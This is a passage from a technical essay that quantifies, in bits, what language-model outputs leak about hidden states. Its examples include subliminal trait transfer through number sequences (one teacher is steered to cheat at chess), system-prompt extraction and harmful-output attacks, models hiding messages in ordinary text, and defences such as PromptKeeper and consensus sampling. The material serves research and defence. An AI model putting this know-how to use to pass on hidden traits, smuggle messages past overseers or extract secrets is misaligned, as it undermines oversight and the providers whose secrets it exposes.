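At some early layers, the model reported its own injections much more often than the other model's. Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states in an earlier version of the paper, but have since withdrawn that interpretation. When they asked the model about itself in a prompt as long as the one about the other model, the rate fell to about the same level, so prompt length could explain the gap.

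Their other results show why it helps to separate whether an injection happened from which concept it contained. If J is whether there was an injection and C is the concept, the chain rule gives

I(J, C; A) = I(J;A) + I(C;A|J)

At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies, and in none of the 30 trials without one. It named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of coherent replies at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8 per cent were "apple". An answer of "apple" is therefore strong evidence of an injection but reveals little about which concept was injected.

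The success rates aren't enough to calculate the second term, which could be as large as log₂ 821, or 9.7 bits. The language model that graded the replies counted related concepts as correct, and wrong answers can also carry information, as the confusion between fear and death shows. In most of these experiments, the injection continued while the model replied, so it could put the concept into the answer directly. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, especially when they had injected it at later layers.

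### A preference passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a hidden preference writes text that seems unrelated to that preference, and a student model acquires the preference by training on the text. The text must contain information about the hidden state, because the student has no access to the teacher's activations.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, told Qwen2.5-7B in a system prompt that it loved cats and asked it to produce number sequences. Using another language model as a filter, they removed sequences with any apparent reference to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or character codes that spell "cat". They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained copy answered "cat" an average of 67.7 per cent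 of the time across six training runs (95 per cent confidence interval 49.0 to 86.4), compared with 2.0 per cent before training.

Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt acts largely like a steering vector. They computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between the cat prompt and a neutral one. Steering a teacher with this vector, without the prompt, also passed on the preference. Keeping the prompt but removing the vector's direction from the activations nearly eliminated the effect.

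In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained a vector to make a teacher model produce a chosen answer, such as "owl" or a whole false statement, and applied it while the teacher wrote lists of three-digit numbers. Across four models, nine animals and eight statements, steering passed on the bias more strongly than a system prompt did. The prompt had a meaningful effect in only one of the four models.

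Morgulis and Hewitt also tried to recover the vector from the numbers. They left the model unchanged and searched for the single vector that made the teacher's sequences most probable. The result pointed in nearly the same direction as the original. When they added the recovered vector to the model, the replies often expressed the bias openly enough for GPT-4o to identify it. Their method is close to the calculation for a list of steering vectors, except that they searched a continuous space for the best candidate instead of scoring a fixed list. They measured the angle between the recovered and original vectors, which can't be converted to bits without a prior over possible vectors.

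### How to measure the numbers in bits

Neither paper reports mutual information. The closest figure comes from Blank and colleagues, who compared how well the original model predicts the cat teacher's numbers with and without the cat system prompt. The average loss (negative log-likelihood per token) was 0.727 without a system prompt and 0.141 lower with the cat prompt. They don't state the unit, but if it is nats, as is usual, the difference is 0.20 bits per token.

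This figure can overstate the leak, as in the hotel example, because it uses the unprompted model's probabilities in place of the marginal likelihood. At 0.20 bits per token, 100 tokens would give 20 bits, but a choice between the cat prompt and no prompt contains at most 1 bit.

One could measure the information about the animal by using Morgulis and Hewitt's nine animal vectors as the candidate set and following the procedure for a steering vector that stays the same throughout a text. The maximum is again 3.17 bits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses 55 animals, which raises the maximum to 5.78 bits. Its teacher models also generate text at a temperature of 1 with no trimming, so plain softmax scores would be correct.

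The scores need one correction if the student sees only filtered sequences. Morgulis and Hewitt kept only lists with 10 to 40 three-digit numbers and consistent separators. For a sequence that passes the filter, the right score is

log₂ p(y | s, kept) = log₂ p(y|s) − log₂ P(kept|s)

where P(kept|s) is the share of sequences that pass under vector s. If half of the owl teacher's sequences pass but only a quarter of the cat teacher's do, leaving out this correction favours owl by 1 bit on every sequence. Over 10,000 sequences, that could easily outweigh the real evidence.

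A teacher keeps the same hidden state for its whole dataset, so the reader can add up each animal's scores over all the sequences. Even a very small leak per sequence could be enough to identify the animal. But the total leak can't exceed 3.17 bits, so two datasets that both identify their animal would get the same value, even if only one changed the student's preference.

The calculation would mean little for a student that receives probabilities as well as text. The output Y must then include those probabilities, which follow directly from the hidden state and the preceding text, so a reader with a short list of possible vectors could usually identify the right one from a single position. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a student this way. It steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher to cheat at a chess benchmark, had the teacher write number sequences, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities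 for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The student cheated more afterwards.

### The same numbers with different students

The data-processing inequality implies that a student can acquire a preference that depends on the teacher's animal only if the training data contain information about that animal. Blank and colleagues' results for the cat teacher's numbers show that the data can contain this information without the student acquiring the preference.

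| Student | "Cat" answers before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's own model | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The mutual information between the teacher's prompt and its numbers doesn't depend on which student is trained on them, but students differ in how much of that information they can use, which we can measure from their answers. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to have the cat prompt or a neutral one, and that a student trained on neutral numbers would answer like the untrained model. One answer from the 7-billion-parameter student then gives 0.41 bits about the teacher's prompt, while one from the 14-billion-parameter student gives about 0.0005 bits, which may be just sampling noise. The dataset must contain at least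 0.41 bits about the prompt, although most of these students could not use that information.

Morgulis and Hewitt report that vector recovery failed in preliminary tests on numbers from prompted teachers. This doesn't show that such numbers contain no information, because Blank and colleagues' student acquired a preference from them. Vector recovery can detect only one fixed vector added across a continuous range of layers, and a system prompt may not have exactly that effect.

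The training method also matters. Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they updated all the student's parameters instead of a small set of added ones, or when they used plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm than the usual one. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer in both cases with steered teachers, after tuning the settings. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated their experiment for three animals, with one training run per setting. Updating all the parameters passed on the preference again, though less strongly for owls and cats. The preference for peacocks didn't appear after two passes through the data in Blank and colleagues' experiments, but it did after ten.

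Some animal preferences never transferred to the student. Blank and colleagues found that prompts about raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on it, and that the matching vectors did not change the original model's favourite animal either. They conclude that the model represents these preferences too weakly for the vectors to affect its behaviour. In a related experiment, students trained on numbers from teachers steered with random vectors still learned those vectors but acquired no recognisable trait.

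The raccoon teacher's numbers may therefore be as easy to identify as the cat teacher's. Scoring both sets under every animal's prompt would test this. If the raccoon numbers revealed almost nothing about the animal, the student had almost nothing to learn from. If they revealed as many bits as the cat numbers, the student had the information but did not develop a preference from it.

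## Secret words and system prompts measured without the model's own probabilities

Scoring the raccoon numbers under every animal's prompt requires access to the teacher model. If the model is closed, or nobody can re-run the source of the text, researchers can take p(y|s) from another source, such as a search engine, or train a network to estimate the leak from samples. A provider who has the probabilities may also prefer a quick yes-or-no test to a measurement.

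### One clue among sixteen words

The Chameleon is a party game about hinting at a secret without giving it away. Every player sees a list of 16 words from a category such as sports or fast-food chains. Everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret, and the chameleon has to bluff. Each player says one related word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by naming the secret word.

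Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play The Chameleon in groups of four, where every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. The models that knew the word gave away too much. When GPT-5 played every role, they caught the chameleon in 64 per cent of games but won none, because the chameleon always worked out the word. They would have won 23 per cent of games by ignoring the word and saying nothing informative.

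The hidden state is the secret word, with a prior entropy of 4 bits, and the output is the clue. To find out how much the clues of GPT-4o players revealed, Karabag and colleagues estimated the likelihood from Google's search counts:

p(clue | word) ≈ pages containing both / pages containing the word

Karabag and colleagues multiplied these ratios across clues and rescaled the 16 results to sum to 1. After one clue, the most probable word was the secret about 40 per cent of the time, against 6.25 per cent by chance. The average posterior entropy fell below 4 bits and kept falling with later clues, but they show this only in a graph and don't state by how much it fell.

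The accuracy of the guesses gives a separate lower bound on the information in the first clue. By Fano's inequality, a reader who is wrong 60 per cent of the time with 16 candidates has at most 3.32 bits of uncertainty left, so the clue must carry at least 0.68 bits. This bound depends only on how often the guesses were right, so it holds even if the search counts are poor.

GPT-4.1, playing the chameleon, named the secret about 85 per cent of the time from the first clue and about 95 per cent of the time from all the clues. These accuracies require at least 2.8 and 3.5 bits of information about the secret, much more than the search counts found. The two sets of clues may have come from different games, but the difference suggests that the search counts missed most of the information.

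The first clue may reveal even more than that. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of zero, so it always chose the most probable token, and its clue was almost determined by the secret word and the conversation so far. An experimenter could therefore record the opening clue for each of the 16 possible secrets, without needing log-probabilities. If all 16 clues are different, each one reveals the full 4 bits to a reader who has the list. If two words produce the same clue, that clue leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

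### Posterior entropy with the wrong probabilities

Prior entropy minus mean posterior entropy equals the mutual information only if the posterior is the true one. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a way to limit how much generated text reveals about a secret chosen from a finite list. Its algorithm tracks the exact posterior, so the difference in entropies estimates the mutual information between the secret and the text, with only sampling error.

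When the probabilities don't come from the model itself, the posterior entropy measures only how confident the method is. Suppose two words are equally likely, and a clue points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. The correct posterior gives that word a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so the clue carries 0.278 bits. A second player then says a synonym of the first clue, which adds no information. Multiplying the likelihoods counts the same evidence twice and raises the probability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.941. The posterior entropy falls to 0.323 bits, and the apparent leak rises to 0.677 bits, more than twice the true value.

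A safer calculation uses the probability that the method gave to the true secret. If q(s|y) is the borrowed posterior, then

I(S;Y) ≥ H(S) + mean of log₂ q(s|y)

where the mean is over real pairs of secrets and clues. The right side is the average gain of a reader with beliefs q, which falls short of the mutual information by the average KL divergence of q from the true posterior. Errors in q can therefore only lower the result. When the reader counts the clue twice, it is 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.941 + 0.2 log₂ 0.059, or 0.113 bits.

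| How the reader treats the clue | Probability given to the word it points to | Prior minus posterior entropy (bits) | Prior entropy plus mean log-probability of the true secret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too cautiously | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.146 |
| Correctly | 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Counts it twice | 0.941 | 0.677 | 0.113 |
| Counts it three times | 0.985 | 0.885 | −0.222 |

The true value is 0.278 bits in every row. The entropy difference can be far too low or far too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The last column never exceeds the true value. The negative value in that column means that a reader this overconfident would do better to ignore the clue.

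In the Chameleon games, later clues kept lowering the posterior entropy but hardly changed how often the secret was the most probable word. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the later players were being strategic, ruling out some words without exposing the secret further. Double counting might also explain the result, because the search-count method treats every clue as independent evidence, so overlapping clues would produce the same pattern. The mean log-probability of the secret could help distinguish these explanations. If it fell as clues were added, the method would be growing overconfident, whereas a rise would mean that the later clues helped identify the secret.

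If a search finds no results containing both a clue and the true word, the method gives the true word a probability of zero, and a single such game makes the lower bound minus infinity. Mixing the posterior with the prior, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, keeps the bound finite, since the log-probability can't fall below log₂(0.1/16), or −7.3 bits. The experimenter can also soften an overconfident posterior by raising its probabilities to a power below 1 and rescaling them. In the two-word example, a power of 1/2 exactly undoes the double counting. The experimenter should choose the power using separate games, because tuning it on the games used for the estimate could push the result above the true value.

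*SNEAK* (2026) is a test based on the same game. A model writes a message that hints at a secret word, and a judge model reads the message and answers with the letter of one candidate. These answers yield only an accuracy. Applying the same lower bound to the probability the judge gives each letter would also give credit when the secret word is a close second choice.

Karabag and colleagues steered two open-weights models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, to give more cryptic clues. Caught chameleons then named the secret 44 per cent less often with Llama and 21 per cent less often with Qwen3. For "burger king", Llama's clues changed from "Whopper, Bun, Patty" to "Sandwich, Fries, Vessel". The new clues are harder for the chameleon to use, but they may not contain less information. If the steered model says "Vessel" only when the secret is Burger King, a reader who can run that model can identify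 the secret from that one word. Computing the steered model's probability of the clues under each of the 16 secrets would show how much of the drop in correct guesses comes from clues that reveal less.

### Critics trained on a success flag

When no likelihood is available, even from another model, a critic trained on samples can estimate the information instead. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) used critics to relate the information in a model's replies to the number of queries an attacker needs. The attacks aimed to extract a system prompt, obtain harmful output, or recover text that a model had been made to forget. The targets were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Attackers saw the reply alone, or the reply with its log-probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both.

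Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the mutual information between what the attacker sees and a flag that records whether the attack succeeded. For system prompts, an attack succeeded if the text it extracted scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. Their critic, a small network on top of the language model RoBERTa, learned to score a reply paired with its own flag higher than a reply paired with a flag from another sample. They trained it with three formulas, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, each of which turns the scores into a lower bound on mutual information, and kept the largest result.

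They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated information, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the number of queries. The seven models' average slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97 for attacks that adapted to earlier replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that didn't. Kaneko and Baldwin say that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1, although they list a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. That is the model's smallest p-value across the tasks, and one value that low is unsurprising among so many tests.

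The fit is close, but the bits don't measure how much of the prompt leaked. A yes-or-no flag holds at most 1 bit, whereas identifying one of 1,000 equally likely system prompts takes about 10 bits. If a chatbot recites its prompt in every reply, the flag is always "success", so it has no entropy and the mutual information is zero, even though the prompt leaks every time. The mutual information is also zero for a chatbot that always paraphrases its prompt too loosely to reach the ROUGE-L threshold.

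For harmful output, a safety classifier sets the flag by reading the reply, so the reply determines the flag. The exact mutual information is therefore the flag's entropy, and log-probabilities or reasoning can change it only by changing how often the attack succeeds.

Part of the inverse relation could then be arithmetic. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the flag has an entropy of 0.081 bits and the attacker needs about 100 attempts. If one in 1,000 succeeds, the entropy is 0.011 bits and the attacker needs about 1,000. These two points give a slope of about −1.2 without any theory of leakage. The arithmetic can't explain all the results, since it doesn't predict the nearly flat slopes for attacks that didn't adapt.

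### When the largest lower bound is too high

Taking the largest of the three bounds, which Kaneko and Baldwin describe as conservative, tends to overstate the lower bound. Each bound is estimated from a finite sample, and picking the largest favours whichever estimate happened to err upwards. If the bounds were known exactly, the largest would still be a valid lower bound. If three independent estimates were each right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the largest would be 0.085 bits too high on average. The three critics share data and design, so their errors are probably correlated and the excess would be smaller, but it would still matter if the true value is only a few hundredths of a bit.

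*Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) notes that MINE has high variance, while InfoNCE varies less but underestimates large values. MINE is also biased upward in small samples, because its formula subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average. It is safer to choose the formula on one set of replies and report its value on another, with an error bar.

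### Checking the query formula

Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who accepts an error probability of ε needs at least this many queries, where I is the information per query:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

They also claim that a well-designed attacker needs hardly more than this. In proving the second claim, they state that when the two values of the flag are equally likely, I equals the average of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, between the distributions of replies under the two values.

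Suppose a chatbot's secret is A or B with equal probability, and it answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Each divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) = 2.54 bits

Half their sum is also 2.54 bits, which is impossible for a secret that contains only 1 bit. The true mutual information compares each distribution with their average, which is 0.5 for each answer:

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

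The divergences do give an upper limit on the mutual information. If the hidden states are equally likely, the limit is the average divergence over all ordered pairs of states, counting a state paired with itself as zero. In this example, that is (2.54 + 2.54)/4, or 1.27 bits. The same method gives a limit for the Chameleon. Karabag and colleagues call a strategy concealing if the divergence between the clue distributions for any two secret words is at most some small α. With 16 words, one clue then reveals at most 15/16 of α.

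The first claim fails in the same example. For an error rate ε of one in 1,000, the formula requires at least log₂(1,000)/0.53, or 19 answers. But an attacker who takes a majority vote over nine independent answers is wrong only 0.09 per cent of the time. The proof wrongly requires the attacker to collect log₂(1/ε) bits, about 10 here, to learn a 1-bit secret. Fano's inequality requires only the secret's entropy minus the uncertainty that the permitted error rate allows, and this difference is always less than 1 bit here.

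For a secret with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound from the looser form of Fano's inequality:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I

This one is sound if I is the most any single query can reveal about the secret. It is also closer to what a chatbot's operator wants to know, since K can be the number of possible prompts.

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an announcement from the authors' university, presents bits per query as a measure of how fast an attack could succeed. Because of the error, a provider who applied the first formula to this example might allow 18 queries, believing the secret was safe, when nine are enough to reveal it.

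### Testing a reply for a leak

A provider that runs its own model has the secret prompt and the token probabilities. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) use both to check each reply for leakage before the user sees it. They consider partial leakage too hard to quantify, so they test whether a reply leaks anything at all.

Their statistic is the mean log-likelihood of the reply's tokens under the secret prompt, which the model computes anyway while writing. Before deployment, the provider collects two sets of replies. The model writes one set without the secret prompt, in answer to an unrelated question. It writes the other with the prompt in place, in answer to a request that makes it repeat the prompt in several languages. The provider scores both sets under the conditions in which the model wrote them and fits a normal distribution to each set of scores. For a new reply with score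 M, the test computes

Λ = density of M among leaking replies / density of M among non-leaking replies

The test treats a reply as leaking unless Λ is below a threshold c. The provider sets c so that the test wrongly clears a chosen proportion α of leaking replies (5 per cent in the main experiments). If the test doesn't clear a reply, the model writes a new one under a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only generic instructions.

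Jiang and colleagues tried to recover 79 real system prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some attacks asked for the prompt directly, and another used a trained network to reconstruct it from 64 answers to ordinary questions. They measured success by token F1, which scores the overlap between the words of the true prompt and those of the attacker's text from 0 to 100.

| | Llama, direct requests | Llama, ordinary questions | Mistral, direct requests | Mistral, ordinary questions |
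|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

The bottom row shows the overlap when the model never receives the secret prompt. PromptKeeper removed about 99 per cent of the excess over this baseline for direct requests, but for ordinary questions it removed 78 per cent with Llama and 60 per cent with Mistral. The weaker result makes sense because the provider calibrates the test on replies that recite the prompt, and an answer to an ordinary question may reveal the prompt's contents without resembling a recitation.

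Jiang and colleagues write their hypotheses as I(r;p) > 0 and I(r;p) = 0, where r is the reply and p the prompt. But mutual information is an average over possible prompts and replies, and a single fixed prompt leaves no uncertainty to reduce. In practice, the test classifies a reply by which of two calibration sets its score resembles more. The result depends on how predictable the reply is, which isn't the same as how much it reveals. A reply that copies the secret prompt can have the same high likelihood, and the same score, as one that states a fact the model would state under any prompt.

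The error rate α doesn't limit how many bits a reply that passes the test can reveal, either. If the secret is one of eight hotel chains and a passing reply names the chain, that reply reveals all 3 bits. The test also examines each reply separately, so small amounts can add up over many passing replies.

The provider's reaction to a detected leak can also reveal information about the secret prompt. Jiang and colleagues tried a version that returned nothing when the test found a leak. The secret prompt set a limit of 100 words, and the chatbot returned nothing when asked to repeat a limit close to 100, but replied when the number was far from it. Each response or lack of one could therefore reveal up to 1 bit about the limit. Writing a new reply under the dummy prompt, instead of returning nothing, removed this difference.

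A provider could turn the test into a measurement by also scoring each reply under the dummy prompt. Suppose a reply written under the secret prompt has probability 2⁻⁴⁰ under that prompt and 2⁻⁴³ under the dummy, and the reader considers the two prompts equally likely. The log-ratio of the reply's probability under the secret prompt to its average probability under the two prompts is then 0.83 bits. Averaging such log-ratios over replies written under both prompts, each time with the prompt that produced the reply in the numerator, estimates how much a reply reveals about which prompt is in use. This takes one extra scoring pass per reply. To measure how much the replies reveal about the prompt's contents, the provider would need a longer list of plausible alternatives, including some that differ from the real prompt only in the secret line.

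## A secret choice among 128 fine-tuned models

PromptKeeper tests each reply after the model has written it. A provider can also add noise while the model writes, to limit in advance how much its replies reveal in total. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani) does this for a model fine-tuned on private documents. It uses the exact posterior its program tracks to estimate how much of the permitted leak actually occurs.

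The private corpus contains 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 artificial records for testing memorisation. Each of the 128 models is GPT-2-small with an adapter (a small set of added parameters) trained on its own subset of the corpus. The subsets overlap, with each record in exactly 64 of them. The system picks one adapter at random and uses it for the whole interaction. This choice is the hidden state, with a prior entropy of 7 bits. A reader who identified the adapter would know exactly which articles it was trained on. The analysis assumes that the reader has the corpus, all 128 adapters and the program, and lacks only the identity of the chosen adapter.

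### From 128 votes to one token

The system produces each token in five steps:

1. GPT-2 without any adapter selects the 200 tokens it considers most probable.
2. Each of the 128 adapters votes for one of these tokens.
3. For each token with a vote, the program adds up the posterior probabilities of the adapters that chose it. From these shares it calculates how much noise to add.
4. It writes the secret adapter's vote as a vector, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others, and adds Gaussian noise. It then releases the token with the largest entry among those that received votes.
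5. It updates the posterior over adapters from the noisy vector, and adds the released token to the text.

If every adapter votes for the same token, the program adds no noise, because a unanimous vote reveals nothing about which adapter is in use. Suppose instead that 96 adapters vote for "river" and 32 for "lake", and all 128 are still equally likely. When two tokens are in dispute and one has a share q of the posterior, the noise along the line joining the two votes has variance

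q(1 − q) / b

where b is the budget, the most information in nats that one token may reveal. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats, the standard deviation is 111, while the votes are only 1.41 apart. If the secret adapter voted for "river", the system releases "river" with probability 50.25 per cent. Seeing the noisy vector would typically change the odds between a "river" adapter and a "lake" adapter by about 1 per cent.

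The text remains usable despite this much noise because the adapters usually agree, and when they don't, either word is one that some adapter chose. When each adapter voted for its most probable token, all 128 agreed at 83.4 per cent of positions. Even with a budget of 2⁻³² nats, the system predicted the next token correctly 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for plain GPT-2 and 43.9 per cent for a single adapter trained on all the articles.

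Always voting for the most probable token makes GPT-2 repeat itself, so in the long runs the adapters sampled their votes. If the adapters sampled separately, they would disagree by chance even when their probabilities were identical. The program therefore draws one random number for each candidate token and adds it to that token's log-probability under every adapter. Each adapter then votes for the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each vote an exact sample from that adapter's probabilities over the 200 tokens. Similar adapters usually pick the same token because they share the random numbers.

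### The guarantee

Let H be the internal history, which contains the adapters' votes, the shared random numbers and the noisy vectors. After T tokens, the guarantee is

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;H) ≤ bT

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, since the program computes the released tokens Y from H. The second follows from the chain rule of information, because each step adds at most b to what the history already reveals.

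This per-token limit holds only if the program fits the noise to the current posterior. Suppose one adapter votes for "lake" and 127 vote for "river". Under the prior, this lopsided split needs little noise. But if earlier releases have left only the "lake" adapter and one of the others as candidates, and the two are equally likely, the vote separates them. Noise fitted to the prior would then let this step reveal about 32 times its budget.

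When a secret stays fixed while an attacker chooses the queries, earlier methods either had a bound that grew with the square of the number of releases or set the noise for the worst case. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) solved this problem for classifiers by having the system track the same posterior as an ideal attacker. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani show that the linear bound still holds when each output becomes part of the next input.

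A budget of 2⁻³² nats per token is 0.00034 bits over a million tokens. Each article has an even chance of being in the secret adapter's training data, and this budget limits an attacker's accuracy in guessing whether it was there to 51.08 per cent. With even odds, the conversion from bits to accuracy is the same as Fano's inequality.

### Estimating the leak from the posterior

The bound bT needs no data, but the leak could be far below it. To estimate it, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use the posterior form of mutual information. With P_T as the program's posterior after T tokens,

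I(S;H) = log₂ 128 − mean entropy of P_T

They ran 100 sessions at each of three budgets. Each session used a single secret adapter to answer 64 prompts with 64 tokens each, 4,096 tokens in all. They recorded the posterior entropy at five points and averaged it over the sessions. The table converts some of their results from nats.

| Budget per token (nats) | Tokens | Permitted leak, bT (bits) | Estimated leak (bits) | Estimated / permitted |
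|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 64 | 0.00141 | 0.00026 | 18.8% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 1,024 | 0.0225 | 0.0039 | 17.1% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 4,096 | 0.0902 | 0.0156 | 17.3% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 4,096 | 0.0056 | 0.00097 | 17.2% |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 4,096 | 0.00035 | 0.000061 | 17.3% |

All 15 ratios were between 17.0 and 18.8 per cent. Ratios at the same budget come from the same sessions, so only the three results at 4,096 tokens are independent. Those were 17.311, 17.209 and 17.318 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.061 percentage points.

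Agreement this close is probably partly luck. When a leak is tiny, the entropy lost in a session is half the variance of the 128 log-probabilities in the posterior (in nats). Even if they varied independently, their variance would fluctuate by about 12.5 per cent from one session to the next. Averaging 100 sessions reduces this to 1.25 per cent, or 0.2 points on a ratio of 17.3. A standard error of at least 0.2 points is therefore more realistic, though the estimate is still very precise for a leak of 0.000061 bits. The relative error doesn't grow as the leak shrinks, as long as the arithmetic is accurate enough to distinguish the posterior entropy from 7 bits.

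The 17 per cent probably arises because the accounting counts b for every token, even though tokens on which all the adapters agree reveal nothing. In a separate test with the same sampling method, the adapters disagreed on 16.8 to 17.4 per cent of tokens. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani call the match only suggestive, because they did not record disagreements in the sessions themselves.

A lemma in Guo, Shamai and Verdú's *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* makes the explanation much stronger. When Gaussian noise is much larger than a signal, the mutual information in nats is half the signal's variance divided by the noise variance, whatever the shape of the signal's distribution. For "river" and "lake", the signal variance is 0.375 and the noise variance is 12,288, which gives 2⁻¹⁶ nats, exactly the budget. The noise formula gives the same result for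 any split and any number of disputed tokens. At the budgets tested, a disputed token therefore uses almost all of b and a unanimous token uses none, so the ratio must be close to the share of disputed tokens.

With larger budgets, a disputed token leaks noticeably less than b. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) proves that when noise is calibrated for a Gaussian signal, any non-Gaussian signal leaks less than the budget, and votes are never Gaussian.

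The 17 per cent reflects how often these particular adapters disagree, and it comes from one corpus, one small model and one division into subsets. Adapters that differed more would use up more of the budget, and repetitive text would use less. When the adapters always voted for their most probable token, agreement rose from 82.5 per cent in 16-token texts to 96.1 per cent in 256-token texts, because the model had started repeating itself. Worse writing can therefore make a system appear to leak less.

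### What the released tokens reveal

The estimates above are for I(S;H). They use a posterior computed from the noisy vectors, which never leave the system, so apart from sampling error each estimate is an upper bound on what the released tokens reveal.

Estimating I(S;Y) itself would require the posterior of a reader who sees only the tokens. Computing that posterior requires the probability of each released token under each of the 128 adapters. The adapters' own softmax probabilities would be wrong here because the vote and the noise also affect which token the system releases. The right probabilities are easy to compute for the first token, since the noise level is known. For later tokens, the noise depends on the program's posterior, which depends on earlier noisy vectors. A reader without those vectors would have to average over all the vectors that could have produced the same text.

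Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani do not measure this gap. They say closing it would require a mechanism that tracks the token reader's posterior with certified likelihoods and calibrates its noise differently.

We can still make a rough estimate. When two tokens are in dispute, releasing the winner is like releasing only the sign of a faint, noisy signal. *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better* (2012) notes that keeping only the sign, with the threshold in the middle, reduces the capacity of such a channel to 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of its original value. For "river" and "lake", a direct calculation also gives 64 per cent of b. Disputed positions had about 2.2 different votes on average, so the tokens probably revealed around 11 per cent of the permitted leak to a reader who also saw the shared random numbers, and less to a reader who saw only the text.

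In one of the memorisation tests, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced the 64 adapters trained on an artificial record to vote for its secret token, then had the system release one token. Without noise, the secret token appeared almost only when the system was using one of those 64 adapters. At a budget of 2⁻⁴ nats, the noise formula predicts that the secret token will appear 27.6 percentage points more often with one of the 64 than with one of the others. The measured differences were between 26.0 and 28.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. By the same formula, the released token reveals 0.056 bits about whether the secret adapter was trained on the record, compared with a budget of 0.090 bits.

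At 2⁻¹⁶ nats there was no detectable difference, yet the secret token still appeared about half the time. Low mutual information means that readers can't tell whether the adapter in use had learned the record, but the system can still print what the record says.

### A bound from probability ratios

The guarantee bT depends on noise that the provider adds. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a bound that needs only a limit on how far the hidden state can raise the probability of any output. They were concerned with models that hide messages in ordinary-looking text or images. Let q_m(y) be the probability of output y when the hidden message is m, and p(y) its probability under a reference model that doesn't depend on the message. If q_m(y) ≤ R p(y) for every message and every output, and the system may also decline to answer, then

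I(M;Y) ≤ log₂(R + 1)

Without the option to decline, the mutual information is at most log₂ R. Each log-ratio measured against the reference is at most log₂ R, so their average is too, and the mutual information never exceeds that average.

A system could send a message through its choice of when to decline to answer, so the proof adds declining to the reference as an outcome with probability 1/(R + 1) and multiplies every other probability by R/(R + 1). Every ratio is then at most R + 1.

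To enforce the limit, Kalai and colleagues draw outputs from several models and tend to reject those to which too few of the models assign high probability. After R rejections, their program returns no answer. In one test, one of three image sources hid a 67-bit number in every picture. With R = 4, the program can reveal at most 2.32 bits per prompt, and over 30 prompts it returned none of that source's pictures.

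The theorem applies to a single fixed prompt, and repeated answers can leak more. If the prompt depends on the message, the reference model's answer may also reveal the message. In that case, Kalai and colleagues bound only the additional leak, using a different measure, maximal leakage.

### Checking a sampled estimate against a bound

For the Lisbon chatbot, the largest probability of any district under any secret prompt is 0.7, so a reference that gives each district a probability of 1/3 makes R equal to 2.1. The chatbot always answers, so one answer can reveal at most log₂ 2.1, or 1.07 bits. The true value is 0.321 bits. A sampled estimate of 1.5 bits with a small standard error would therefore mean that something was wrong, even though it is below the 2 bits of prior entropy.

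For paragraphs, the experimenter needs a value of R that holds for every possible text. The largest ratio in a sample isn't enough, because a text outside the sample might have a larger one.

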